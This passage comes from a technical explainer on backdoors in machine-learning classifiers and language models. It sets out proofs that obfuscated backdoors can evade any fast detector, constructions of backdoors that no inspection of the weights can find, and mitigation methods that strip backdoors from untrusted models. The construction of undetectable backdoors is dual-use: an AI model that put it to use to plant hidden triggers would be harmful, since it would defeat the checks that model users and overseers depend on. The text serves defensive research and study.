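If the answer is yes, shallow circuits would be the example that Christiano and colleagues lack, a natural class that is efficiently defendable but, as far as anyone knows, not efficiently learnable. Random functions separate defendability from learnability only in a contrived way. Decision trees nearly qualify, but the depth rule covers only uniform or similar input distributions, and someone may still find a fast algorithm that learns trees from uniform samples.

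The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has added the search to its research agenda. AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* calls the existence of such a class a central theoretical challenge for defence against backdoors, and invites researchers to identify one. AISI offered up to £1 million in funding through a programme covering this agenda. Applications have closed, and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

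No one appears to have published an answer to the challenge as of early December 2026. The newest theoretical work on the subject, by Kaneko in October, assumes that the defender can reconstruct the relevant function in polynomial time. Kaneko points out that a class containing an unlearnable function can't meet this assumption, so the theorem applies only to efficiently learnable classes.

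## Polynomial-size circuits: a class too rich for any fast defence

Christiano and colleagues proved that no fast detector can defend the class of all *polynomial-size circuits*, provided that two cryptographic assumptions hold (Theorem 5.5). These circuits can have any depth, but their number of gates is at most some polynomial in n. Every program that runs in polynomial time has an equivalent circuit of this kind, so the class includes any classifier the bank could use in practice, even a neural network. Nobody knows whether a fast detector can defend the class of shallow circuits.

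If one-way functions exist and *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of rewriting circuits to hide how they work, is possible, then there is an attacker against whom any polynomial-time detector can do only negligibly better than random guessing. For any polynomial p, no such detector can win against this attacker with probability 1/2 + 1/p(n) once n is large enough.

The attacker changes the function on a single input out of 2ⁿ, so ε is 2⁻ⁿ. With the other classes, a smaller ε made the defender's job easier, but here even the smallest possible change goes unnoticed. (This attacker writes the whole circuit, and so has far more power than one who can only mislabel training data.)

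### A pseudorandom function with one value missing

The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no fast algorithm can distinguish from random bits without the key. Let C_K be a circuit that computes the function with key K and returns one bit.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 how to build such a function from a *pseudorandom generator*, a fast procedure that stretches a short random string into a longer one that still looks random. Suppose the generator turns each string into two new strings, a left one and a right one. To evaluate the function on an input, we start with K and read the input bit by bit, moving to the left string for a 0 and the right string for a 1. The first bit of the last string is the output. The strings form a tree with 2ⁿ endpoints, but reaching any one takes only n steps.

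The owner of K can *puncture* the key at one input, making a new key that gives the right value on every other input but leaves the value at the chosen input looking like a random bit.

Suppose n = 3 and the chosen input is 101. The path to it passes through the strings at positions 1 and 10. The owner hands over the strings at positions 0, 11 and 100, which lie just off this path. From the string at 0, anyone can compute the values of the four inputs that begin with 0. The string at 11 gives the values of 110 and 111, and the string at 100 gives the value of 100. Together, the three strings give the values of seven of the eight inputs. The value at 101 comes from the string at 10, which the owner keeps secret.

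For 100-bit inputs, the punctured key has 100 strings, so it is still short. Three groups of cryptographers noticed in 2013 and 2014 that one-way functions are enough for puncturing.

### Hiding how a circuit works

An *obfuscator* rewrites a circuit so that it computes the same function but is hard to understand. Ideally, the rewritten circuit would reveal only what an observer could learn by querying it. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that this is impossible in general. In *Obfuscation* (2026), Vitalik Buterin explains that someone who has a program's code can always run the program on that code, which someone who can only send queries can't do.

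Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal. It requires that if someone obfuscates one of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function, no fast observer can tell which one it was. For example, the circuits could be NOT (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂) and x₁ AND x₂, with idle gates added to the second so that the sizes match.

This guarantee covers only circuits that agree on every input, so it can't directly hide the difference between a clean circuit and a backdoored one, which disagree on the trigger. The attacker needs the punctured key to get around this limit.

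### From the clean circuit to the backdoored one

The attacker takes D to be uniform, picks a random key K, and submits the obfuscated version of C_K as the original function f. When the referee draws the trigger x*, the attacker punctures the key at x* and writes a new circuit that returns the opposite of C_K(x*) on x* and uses the punctured key on every other input. The attacker then obfuscates this circuit to get f*.

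If the trigger is 101 and C_K(101) is 0, the new circuit returns 1 on 101 and uses the strings at 0, 11 and 100 for every other input. It contains the trigger and the false answer, but not K.

The defender has to tell (f, x), the clean circuit with a random input, from (f*, x*), the backdoored circuit with its trigger. Christiano and colleagues go from the first pair to the second in three steps and show that no fast defender can detect any of them. They use an extra circuit f̃ that never appears in the game. It is the obfuscated version of a circuit like the attacker's, except that it gives the correct answer on the trigger: "on 101, return 0; otherwise use the strings at 0, 11 and 100".

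1. **From (f, x) to (f, x\*).** The attacker chose f before the referee drew the trigger, so x and x* are both uniformly random strings that have nothing to do with f. The two pairs have exactly the same distribution, and this step needs no cryptography.
2. **From (f, x\*) to (f̃, x\*).** The circuits behind f and f̃ compute the same function, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. (The attacker pads the smaller circuit to make the sizes equal.) The detector also sees x*, which is written into only one of the circuits. This doesn't help, because the guarantee holds even against an observer who knows both circuits in full.
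3. **From (f̃, x\*) to (f\*, x\*).** The two circuits differ only in the answer written into them for the trigger. Suppose a fast detector could tell them apart. Then someone who had only the punctured key could guess the missing value, write the guess into the circuit, obfuscate it and run the detector to find out whether the guess was right. Puncturing rules this out. The argument also requires a fast obfuscator, since the guesser has to run it.

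A detector that wins with probability 1/2 + 1/p(n) must accept the first pair with probability at least 2/p(n) higher than the last. The first step cannot contribute to this difference, so either the second or the third must contribute at least 1/p(n). The detector would then break either the obfuscator or the punctured function.

The first step depends on the rule that the trigger is chosen at random after f. This rule makes defence possible for simpler classes. Here it also ensures that the trigger looks like any other input.

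### An unlimited defender still wins

Polynomial-size circuits have descriptions of polynomial length, so their VC dimension is also polynomial. The vote of Theorem 4.1 therefore works if the defender has unlimited computing time. With 100-bit inputs and descriptions a billion bits long, the defender would lose fewer than one game in 10¹⁹.

Against this attacker, a defender could search for the key. Suppose K has 100 bits. The defender runs the suspect circuit on 10,000 random inputs, tries all 2¹⁰⁰ keys and keeps one that reproduces every output. A key that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs passes this test with probability below 10⁻⁴³. There are about 10³⁰ keys, so the one the defender keeps will almost certainly be right on at least 99% of inputs. The defender then uses it to predict the original's answer on the input in question.

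This is the relearned reference again, and it needs only 10,000 samples, but the search would take about 40 trillion years at a billion keys per second. The barrier in Theorem 5.5 is therefore entirely computing time.

### Being unlearnable is not enough

Relearning fails against the attack because no fast learner can predict a pseudorandom function. The special-cased random functions are just as hard to learn, but a defender can still protect them by reading the special input from the description.

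The functions in Theorem 5.5 are very similar because each agrees with a pseudorandom function on every input except possibly one. General circuits help the attacker by allowing the same function to be written in many ways, including ways that hide the change.

The attacker needs both a description that hides the tampering and an original function whose answer on the trigger is unpredictable. If the original function is a monotone conjunction, the elimination algorithm still learns a good reference even when the attacker obfuscates the backdoored version perfectly, because the algorithm uses only the circuit's outputs. That reference will probably disagree with the backdoored circuit on the trigger.

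In the proof, the original function is unpredictable everywhere. No bank would accept such a classifier, because it would appear to approve applicants at random. A more believable classifier might apply a sensible rule to 90% of applicants and decide the rest pseudorandomly. If a fast learner can work out the rule and whom it covers, the defender can detect triggers among the 90%, and this attack works only on the other 10%. The theorem rules out a fast detector that protects every circuit, but many individual circuits may still be easy to protect.

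### The defender who knows the key

The attack also depends on keeping K secret. A defender who has the key can compute C_K on the input and compare the result with the suspect's answer. The two differ only on the trigger, so a single evaluation is enough to detect it. Only the last of the proof's three steps fails, because the defender can now compute the value at x*.

Christiano and colleagues raise this because of the AI systems that motivated their work. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like this obfuscated circuit, but could much more plausibly produce a model that is obfuscated in a looser sense. The people who train a model have its training data and a record of the whole process, which might be enough to detect a trigger however obscure the final weights are. The researchers would therefore like to see versions of the game in which the defender learns more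 about how the function was made.

How much this helps depends on what the defender learns. The key K is as good as a clean copy of the original function, but most training records are not, and an attacker may be able to make them look legitimate. In one attack by Goldwasser and colleagues, the outside firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The firm can then show the bank the data, the finished weights and even those random numbers, and no fast test will detect the tampering.

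Using cryptographic methods for checking outsourced computations, the firm could prove to the bank that it ran the algorithm correctly. But because this attack needs only bad randomness, the bank would also have to supply the random numbers or obtain proof that the firm drew them fairly. Goldwasser and colleagues add that such checks suit a bank that is only renting computers. If the bank is also paying for the firm's expertise, it has no agreed algorithm to check against.

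### Backdoors that no inspection of the weights can find

That attack defeats static detection. A backdoor that is undetectable at runtime is also undetectable statically, since a runtime defender could ignore the input and apply a static test. The converse is false, and the special-cased random functions are a counterexample.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved static undetectability in two forms. An attacker can backdoor any classifier so that a defender who can only query it will never find an input whose answer has changed. For certain networks with one hidden layer, the backdoor stays hidden even from a defender who has all the weights. Both results assume that particular mathematical problems are hard, so they apply only to defenders with limited computing time.

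Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed this limit for a large class of deep networks. They showed that the backdoored and honestly trained models have nearly the same probability distribution, weights included, so extra computing time barely helps to tell them apart. The class has some restrictions, such as requiring a fixed random first layer that compresses n input numbers into m.

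"Nearly" is weaker here than it usually is in cryptography. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the guarantee limits a detector's advantage to about √(m/n), which is 1% if the layer compresses n = 1,000,000 numbers into m = 100. The backdoor is also unusual in that its owner can take any input and produce a very different one that the network treats as almost identical. Honest networks contain such pairs too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them in a reasonable time. A search for suspicious pairs therefore can't show that someone has tampered with the model, because the attacker's only advantage is knowing how to find them.

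Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the two white-box attacks from 2022. Someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even more effectively than the owner's do, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

Neither paper rules out runtime detection. Goldwasser and colleagues offer a runtime defence that runs the classifier on many copies of the input with random noise added and combines the answers. This can neutralise a backdoor if the attacker has to stay close to the original input and the defender knows how close. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, and responding with heavy noise may ruin the classifier for honest inputs.

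For the deep networks, Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using the secret to prove who trained a model, which anyone can check by running the model on two inputs. So a backdoor that no one can find by studying the weights can be easy to confirm once its owner reveals it. At runtime, though, the defender would see only the altered input of the pair, and the theorem doesn't settle whether that is enough to detect the backdoor.

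*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a different kind of static result. Suppose a defender wants to know whether an attacker could use a single small patch to make a network misclassify every photograph in a given set. If the patch has ten pixels and each can take one of 16 shades, there are about a trillion candidates. Checking even one is hard, because the defender has to establish that it works on every photograph in the set.

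Wurm proved that this problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains problems of the form "is there a patch that works for all inputs?". The usual robustness check, which tests whether all inputs near a given one get the same answer, is one level easier. A defender therefore can't reduce the search for a patch to a polynomial number of robustness checks, unless many complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are the same.

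This result concerns the hardest networks, and a typical network may be much easier to check. Wurm notes that neither this theorem nor the one from 2022 implies the other, since the earlier one concerns backdoors that an attacker plants in a particular way. The new theorem also doesn't apply to the backdoor detection game, where the defender judges one input and doesn't need to search for a patch.

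Obfuscation can also hide backdoors in neural networks. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, work from 2024 did this for some networks and language models, but even the models without backdoors had to contain obfuscated circuits.

### One-way functions after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Any result like Theorem 5.5 must rest on an unproved assumption, because proving it unconditionally would also prove that P and NP are different. If P equals NP, a fast algorithm can find a small circuit that fits any given sample. Polynomial-size circuits would then be efficiently PAC learnable, and by Corollary 5.2 a fast detector could defend them.

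In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each an OR of three variables or their negations. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the exponent of OpenAI's algorithm as O(n log log n/√(log n)), which grows more slowly than cn. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a similar algorithm without human input.

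P versus NP remains open, as Fortnow noted in November in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The existence of one-way functions would imply that P and NP are different but not that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, so one-way functions could exist even if the hypothesis is false.

The new algorithm is also little help in inverting most candidate one-way functions. Suppose a function takes n bits and its circuit has n² gates. Translating "find an input that gives this output" into 3-SAT requires about one variable per gate, or n² in all. For large n, the algorithm would take longer than trying all 2ⁿ inputs. It is faster only when the circuit has barely more gates than input bits. Computational Complexity makes the same point about other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

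The algorithm offers no gain at any practical size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

*Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* sets out conditions under which the Exponential Time Hypothesis would imply that some form of one-way function exists. Now that the hypothesis has been refuted, that argument no longer supports one-way functions, but its failure is no reason to doubt that they exist.

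### The assumptions behind obfuscation

In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built an indistinguishability obfuscator from well-studied assumptions. These assumptions have to be *subexponential*, meaning that an attacker needs time at least 2 to the power kᶜ to solve a problem of size k, for some constant c above 0. The usual security proofs need this because they compare two circuits one input at a time, and with 2ⁿ inputs the attacker's chance of success on each must be far below 2⁻ⁿ. If c is 1/2 and n is 100, problems of size somewhat above 10,000 are hard enough.

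The word "subexponential" can be confusing here because it also describes the new 3-SAT algorithm. But for large n, the algorithm's running time exceeds 2 to the power nᶜ for every c below 1, so it can refute an assumption of hardness 2ᶜⁿ but not one of hardness 2 to the power √n.

One ingredient of the 2021 obfuscator, a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, shows the difference. The new algorithm can decide whether any seed produces a given output, with one variable per seed bit, so such a generator can no longer have hardness 2ᶜⁿ. But the obfuscator never needed that much hardness. To break subexponential assumptions in general, one would want subexponential algorithms for all of NP, which according to Computational Complexity would require solving 3-SAT in time 2 to the power n^o(1). OpenAI's result is far from this.

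The obfuscator also uses special algebraic groups built from elliptic curves, and these may be more exposed to attack. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly on December 5 that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to replace systems based on factoring and elliptic curves. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report that AI companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

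If the weaknesses extend to the groups in the obfuscator but make attacks only moderately faster, the designer would just need to use larger groups. An attack that beat every subexponential bound would invalidate the security proof, and so would a large quantum computer. Even then, obfuscation might be possible by other means, and one-way functions would exist as long as one candidate remained secure.

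In practice, running time is a much bigger obstacle for the attacker. Vitalik estimates that the obfuscators with the best security proofs take more than λ¹⁰ steps, where λ measures the desired security and is usually at least 100, which gives over 10²⁰ steps. A second family, called diamond iO, is much faster but relies on newer assumptions about lattices, and it is still too slow to run.

Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, describes a third approach, *local mixing*, which adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly replaces small pieces with equivalent ones. Its security doesn't reduce to any well-studied problem. Its designers hope to gain confidence in it through repeated attacks and repairs, as cryptographers did with hash functions, and to use AI to compress decades of that work into a few years. Vitalik calls it a risky bet because so many earlier attempts to hide the workings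 of a program have failed.

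## Linear and Fourier-heavy functions: removing a backdoor when the attacker picks the trigger

The defences so far have relied on a random trigger, but a real attacker would choose the trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) allows this, but it assumes that the true labels and the distribution of inputs are fixed and outside the attacker's control, and it doesn't require the defender to say whether the model has a backdoor. The defender only has to replace the model's answers with ones that the attacker couldn't influence.

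Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The seller could build in a secret list of people whose returns always pass, and a random draw would almost never pick one of them. They compare their defence to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen and does no harm if there are none. (The comparison comes from Or Zamir, who worked on the undetectable backdoors of 2022.)

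### Correcting a program with its own answers

The technique goes back to work in the 1980s on getting right answers from a program that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs.

To add 370 and 850, the user picks a random number, say 520, and runs the program three times. It returns 370 + 520 = 890, then 850 − 520 = 330, and finally 890 + 330 = 220. The random number cancels out, so 220 is also the answer to 370 + 850.

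All three answers are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats the procedure with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, without looking for the errors. If the errors are evenly spread, the majority answer from 301 repetitions is wrong less than once in 10,000 tries.

An attacker could defeat this particular scheme. To make 370 + 850 come out wrong, they could have the program add one too many whenever the first number is 370. This changes only one addition in a thousand, but it makes the first step wrong whatever the random number is, so the majority answer is 221.

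Against an attacker, each query must therefore look like a random input on its own, whichever input the defender wants answered. The attacker can't corrupt the model's answers to many such queries without making it wrong on a noticeable share of all inputs. The Goldreich–Levin queries for decision trees were safe for the same reason.

### What counts as removing a backdoor

Many models can be equally accurate on a population. Goldwasser and colleagues treat a backdoor as any malicious choice among these models. Their remedy, *canonicalisation*, replaces the attacker's choice with one the defender would have been happy to make.

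A *mitigator* can query the suspect model and draw labelled samples from the true population. It is secure for a family of populations if each population has an "ideal" distribution over clean models that doesn't depend on the suspect. Whatever suspect the attacker supplies, as long as its error rate is at most ε₀, two things must hold, except with negligible probability:

- the mitigator's output is essentially the same as a model drawn from the ideal distribution;
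- the output has an error rate of at most ε₁.

In the strongest version, "essentially the same" is measured by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If this distance is negligible, an event such as "the new model approves this applicant" is almost equally likely whether the suspect model is backdoored or honest.

The defender can check the suspect's error rate on the order of 1/ε₀² clean samples, so the only security assumption is that the population belongs to the family.

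This definition doesn't require a correct answer on the trigger. In the earlier example, the attacker took the indicator function of x* and changed its single 1 to a 0. A mitigator may return 0 on x* for both the original and the tampered function. The attacker then gains nothing by tampering, but the original answer is lost.

A *global* mitigator outputs a whole clean model, while a *local* mitigator outputs only a clean answer on one given input, which can take far less work. Either kind must take less work than learning from scratch, since a defender with clean samples can always discard the suspect model and train a new one. Using the suspect model can save work because the defender may query it on chosen inputs, whereas clean samples are drawn at random.

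### A whole clean model for Fourier-heavy functions

The global result applies to inputs of n uniformly random bits. As in the method for learning decision trees, the defender describes a function by its *Fourier coefficients*, which are its correlations with parity functions. A function is *τ-heavy* if every nonzero coefficient is at least τ in absolute value.

Suppose the bank records 100 yes-or-no facts and approves applicants who have a steady job and either have no debts or own a home. This rule has a correlation of 3/4 with the function that indicates only whether the applicant has a steady job. It has a correlation of 1/4 or −1/4 with each of the other seven parity functions of the same three facts (counting the constant function), and zero with every other parity function, so it is 1/4-heavy.

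A function that depends on only d of its input bits, called a *d-junta*, is at least 2/2ᵈ-heavy, and so is a decision tree of depth d.

The mitigator works as follows.

1. Run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the suspect to list the parity functions that have a large correlation with it. The list must include every correlation of at least 2τ/3 and none below τ/2.
2. Use clean samples to estimate how strongly each listed parity function correlates with the true labels.
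3. Add up the listed parity functions, weighted by these estimates, and answer according to the sign of the sum.

If the suspect departs from the bank's rule on 1 applicant in 3,000, each correlation changes by at most 2/3,000. The eight large correlations stay above 0.249 and the others stay below 0.001, so the algorithm almost certainly lists the same eight whichever applicants the attacker chose. The attacker can't affect the weights, because they come from clean samples.

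Taking the weights from the suspect as well could leave a backdoor in place. A small shift in the weights could change the sign of the sum on an input where the sum is close to zero, and this attacker can choose such an input as the trigger.

The true labels may be noisy, as long as some τ-heavy function fits them well. For yes-or-no labels, the theorem requires both that function and the suspect to be wrong on at most a fraction (τ/12)² of inputs, which is 1 in 2,304 for the bank's rule. (The square comes from a proof that also covers models with real-valued outputs. With yes-or-no answers, two functions that are each wrong on at most a fraction ε₀ of inputs have correlations within 4ε₀ of each other, so the list would still come out right for ε₀ up to τ/12, or 1 in 48 here.)

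As with decision trees, queries avoid the slow search for the relevant bits. For juntas of log n bits, the standard method using only random samples takes about n^(log n) steps, and Goldwasser and colleagues cite a conjecture that no method limited to such samples runs in polynomial time. With queries, the mitigator runs in polynomial time, and the number of clean samples it needs for a given τ doesn't grow with n.

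However, the suspect has to be very accurate. With 1,000 bits, of which ten matter, τ is 1/512, and the theorem allows an error rate of only about 1 in 38 million.

### One clean answer for nearly linear functions

Suppose the bank's model instead sets a credit limit close to a weighted sum of n measured quantities plus a constant. Each applicant is now a point in n-dimensional space, and the local result assumes that these points are uniformly distributed over a convex region inside a ball of radius 1.

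It also assumes that some exactly linear function h comes within δ/(20n) of the true label on at least 99% of inputs, and that the suspect does too. The mitigator then gives an answer within δ of h(x*) for *every* input x*, except with probability at most 4e⁻ˢ, where the defender chooses s. It makes at most 640s queries and uses no clean samples.

The mitigator uses points on a straight line because the method for modular addition doesn't work directly here. That method would add the suspect's values at a random point u and at x* − u, but x* − u might lie outside the region, where the suspect could return anything. Even if x* − u lies inside, its distribution depends on x*, which the attacker chose.

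1. Draw a uniformly random point x, and draw a line from x* through x to the edge of the region.
2. Choose a second point x′ on this line in such a way that x′, taken by itself, is also uniformly distributed over the region.
3. Query the suspect at both points, and extend the straight line through the two values back to x*.
4. Repeat this 320s times, discard pairs whose points are too close together, and return the median of the remaining answers.

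In the second step, the mitigator picks x′ on the line at distance r from x* with probability density proportional to rⁿ⁻¹. In a 100-dimensional ball centred at x*, this puts nearly all of the points close to the edge. If the mitigator chose x′ uniformly along the line, half of the points would lie within half the radius, a region that holds only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, and the attacker could corrupt that whole region without anyone noticing.

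Because x and x′ are each uniformly distributed, the suspect is usually accurate at both. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, in expectation, at least two thirds of the pairs the mitigator keeps give good answers. The median answer is then very likely to be good.

This method magnifies small errors. In high dimensions, x and x′ are usually close to each other and far from x*. Suppose h is 4 at x*, 5.96 at distance 0.98 from it and 5.98 at distance 0.99. If the suspect returns 5.981 for the last value, extending the line back to x* gives 3.902 instead of 4, so an error of 0.001 becomes nearly 0.1. The suspect's error therefore has to be much smaller than δ. For 100 quantities and δ = 0.1, it has to be within 0.00005 on nearly all inputs.

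With s = 10, the mitigator makes at most 6,400 queries, regardless of n, and fails with probability below 0.02%. The number of clean samples needed to learn a new linear function grows at least in proportion to n. The saving is therefore greatest when n is large, which is also when the suspect has to be most accurate.

### Limiting the attacker's control within the error bar

The attacker can still choose any answer in the range h(x*) ± δ. This might matter to a bank that cares about small amounts, since a favoured customer could always get a limit at the top of the range.

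Goldwasser and colleagues give a second mitigator that removes any such systematic favour. It needs clean samples whose labels equal h plus random noise that is symmetric about zero and rarely large. The mitigator compares these labels with the suspect model's outputs to estimate how far the attacker has shifted the outputs, then subtracts that estimate. The corrected outputs are distributed symmetrically around h(x*), so their average equals h(x*) for every x*.

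The mitigator combines the answers by dividing them into batches, taking the median of each batch and averaging the medians. The more usual median of averages would fail because a single extreme value can ruin a batch's average, and most batches may contain one.

The second mitigator also magnifies errors less as n grows, but its guarantee is useful only with a very large number of clean samples. The proof bounds the probability of a large error by 4exp(−(ln s)²/1152), where s is now the number of clean samples, and this bound is below 1 only when s exceeds about 10¹⁷.

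The line method also extends to polynomials of degree d. The mitigator queries d + 1 points on a line through x* and fits a polynomial to the values. Errors can grow by a factor of 4(80nd²)ᵈ, which is about four billion for n = 100 and d = 2.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. The polynomial (1 − |x|²)², where |x| is the distance from the centre, equals 1 at the centre of the ball. In 10,000 dimensions, it is below 0.0001 on all but a fraction e⁻⁵⁰ of the ball. If a mitigator has only a suspect that returns 0 everywhere, it can't determine whether the right answer at the centre is 0 or 1.

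### Why the distribution has to be special

Both mitigators require a known input distribution. Feldman's theorem on membership queries implies that mitigating a backdoor under every distribution would be no easier than learning from scratch.

The mitigator has to work when the suspect is honest and returns the true labels. A learner that has only clean samples and no suspect can therefore draw a large sample, treat it as the entire population and run the mitigator on it. When the mitigator queries an input in the sample, the learner looks up its label. For any other input, the learner can make up an answer, because the imagined population never contains that input.

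A model that is accurate on a large enough sample is nearly as accurate on the real population. The learner therefore achieves what the mitigator would, in about the same time plus the time to draw the sample, without using a suspect model.

The argument fails when inputs must be uniform. Inputs drawn from only a few thousand of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings are not uniform over all of them, so the mitigator's guarantee doesn't cover them. The guarantee also applies only to black-box access, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether reading the suspect model's description would help.

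A uniform distribution isn't enough by itself, though. If the true labels are independent coin tosses, querying one input gives no information about the label of any other, so a query is no more useful than a random sample.

### Why averaging over nearby inputs fails

The noise defence that Goldwasser and colleagues offered in 2022 is a form of *randomised smoothing*, which combines a model's answers at many points near the input. It can help when the model is right at most of those points. This is often true for *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool an honest model.

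A malicious model may not have this property, because the attacker can corrupt its answers at the chosen input and at every point nearby. In the 100-dimensional ball, the attacker could give false answers at every point within 0.5 of the centre while changing the model on only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume. All the nearby queries would then return the attacker's answer, but the line method sends almost none of its queries to that region.

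### Comparison with the detection game

Christiano and colleagues were working on the detection game at about the same time. Goldwasser and colleagues list five differences between the two models.

| | Detection game | Oblivious defence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the labels | None: the original function is in the class and gives every label | Allowed: some function in the class only has to fit well |
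| Who chooses | The attacker chooses the distribution, and the trigger is random | Nature chooses the distribution, and the attacker chooses the trigger |
| Source of labels | The suspect function only | The suspect and, for some mitigators, clean samples |
| Access to the suspect | White-box | Black-box |
| What the defender must achieve | Exact recovery: know the original's answer on the trigger | A canonical answer: accurate on average, and the same whatever the suspect |

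Goldwasser and colleagues think the last difference may be the most important. It also explains why their attacker can choose the trigger. A defender in the detection game generally couldn't handle an attacker-chosen trigger, because it couldn't tell which of two similar functions was the original. A mitigator doesn't need to know, because it only has to give essentially the same answer for both.

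Each model has guarantees that the other lacks. The vote protects any class of small VC dimension under any distribution, given enough time and a small enough ε. The mitigators run quickly and protect every input, but only for populations with a particular structure.

### When removal is possible but detection is not

A defender with a mitigator could try to use it as a detector by flagging any input on which the suspect and the mitigator disagree, the same comparison as with a relearned reference. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies when this comparison works.

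In their setting, an honest trainer produces a model and gives it to an attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs meant to fool it. A defence by detection must flag the batch if the model gets too many of the inputs wrong. A defence by mitigation may return correct answers instead. Neither defence may flag ordinary inputs often.

For classification, where each input has one right answer, either kind of defence can be turned into the other. A detector becomes a mitigator if it returns the model's answers along with its flag. A mitigator becomes a detector if it flags batches on which its answers differ too often from the model's.

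The second conversion fails for tasks such as writing text, where an input can have many good answers. Two good models will usually give different answers, so a disagreement isn't suspicious. Under several cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task of this kind for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

The inputs in this task are questions of varying difficulty, and a valid answer to one question is itself a harder question. A model trained on K samples can answer questions up to about level K. The attacker starts with an easy question and feeds each answer back to the model as the next question until the model fails. Half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted, so the attacker encrypts the question the model failed on, and no efficient detector can distinguish it from an ordinary input.

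The defender can still remove the backdoor by drawing some fresh samples and training a slightly stronger model. The number of extra samples is proportional to √K, so for K = 10,000 it is a constant multiple of 100. Detecting the backdoor remains impossible even with far more samples.

Gluch and Goldwasser note that the equivalence for classification may not hold when the trainer is malicious, as in a backdoor attack. One obstacle is that the canonical answer can match the suspect model's answer because both are wrong on a particular trigger, as in the indicator example.

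### How to train a well-behaved classifier

Mitigation assumes that a simple, well-behaved function already fits the population. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) ask how to efficiently train a well-behaved classifier, by which they mean one whose answer seldom changes when the input changes slightly.

They measure this by the *boundary volume*, the probability that a random input lies within distance r of an input that gets a different answer. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. The learner has to compete with every function whose boundary volume is at most Kr at every distance r. K is constant for a function that accepts the points inside a ball, but it can grow as d^(1/4) for general convex sets.

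Earlier algorithms could learn such functions accurately, but they classified points by the sign of a polynomial, which may change between neighbouring points over much of the space. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) solved this problem for classifiers with a single flat boundary. Part of the method changes the label of any point that is labelled differently from nearly all its neighbours. This doesn't extend to, say, a classifier that accepts only a thin band between two parallel planes, because the correction would relabel the whole band.

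The new algorithm learns a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate a. The prediction at x comes from Q(x, 0), and Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r) are lower and upper bounds on the predictions at points within distance r of x.

To make the bounds valid, the learner requires Q to increase with a at least as fast as it changes in any direction of x. If y is within r of x, moving from (x, r) to (y, 0) lowers a by at least the distance moved in x, so Q(y, 0) is at most Q(x, r). The lower bound works the same way. The learner minimises its error while keeping the average gap between the bounds small. The full algorithm relaxes the requirement slightly and smooths the polynomial. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed using an extra coordinate.

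The resulting classifier has an error rate within ε of the best possible for this class and a boundary volume at most a constant times Kr. When Kr is no larger than about ε, the running time is roughly d to the power K²/ε², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. With d = 100, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10²⁰⁰ steps, so the result is far from practical. Lower bounds suggest that a large class of learning methods can't do much better.

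Lange and colleagues point out that a defender could also use the algorithm on an untrusted classifier. The defender uses the classifier to label fresh Gaussian inputs and learns a replacement from them. If the classifier is close to a well-behaved function, the replacement keeps most of its predictions. The probability that some change of size r or less alters the replacement's prediction on a random input is at most a constant times Kr. This holds even if the original classifier has a backdoor near every input.

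In the example of the bank whose supplier sells applicants a secret change to a few digits, such a replacement would make the change useless to most buyers. The replacement could still give wrong answers on some triggered inputs, and an attacker who can choose the starting input may find one of them.

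## Language models poisoned through training labels: what can be installed can be relearned

The attackers in the previous sections could hand over any function in the class, or any model that passed an accuracy test. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less control, because the training procedure determines what the model learns. Kaneko proved that this favours the defender, because if labelled examples are enough to teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can also learn which inputs are triggers.

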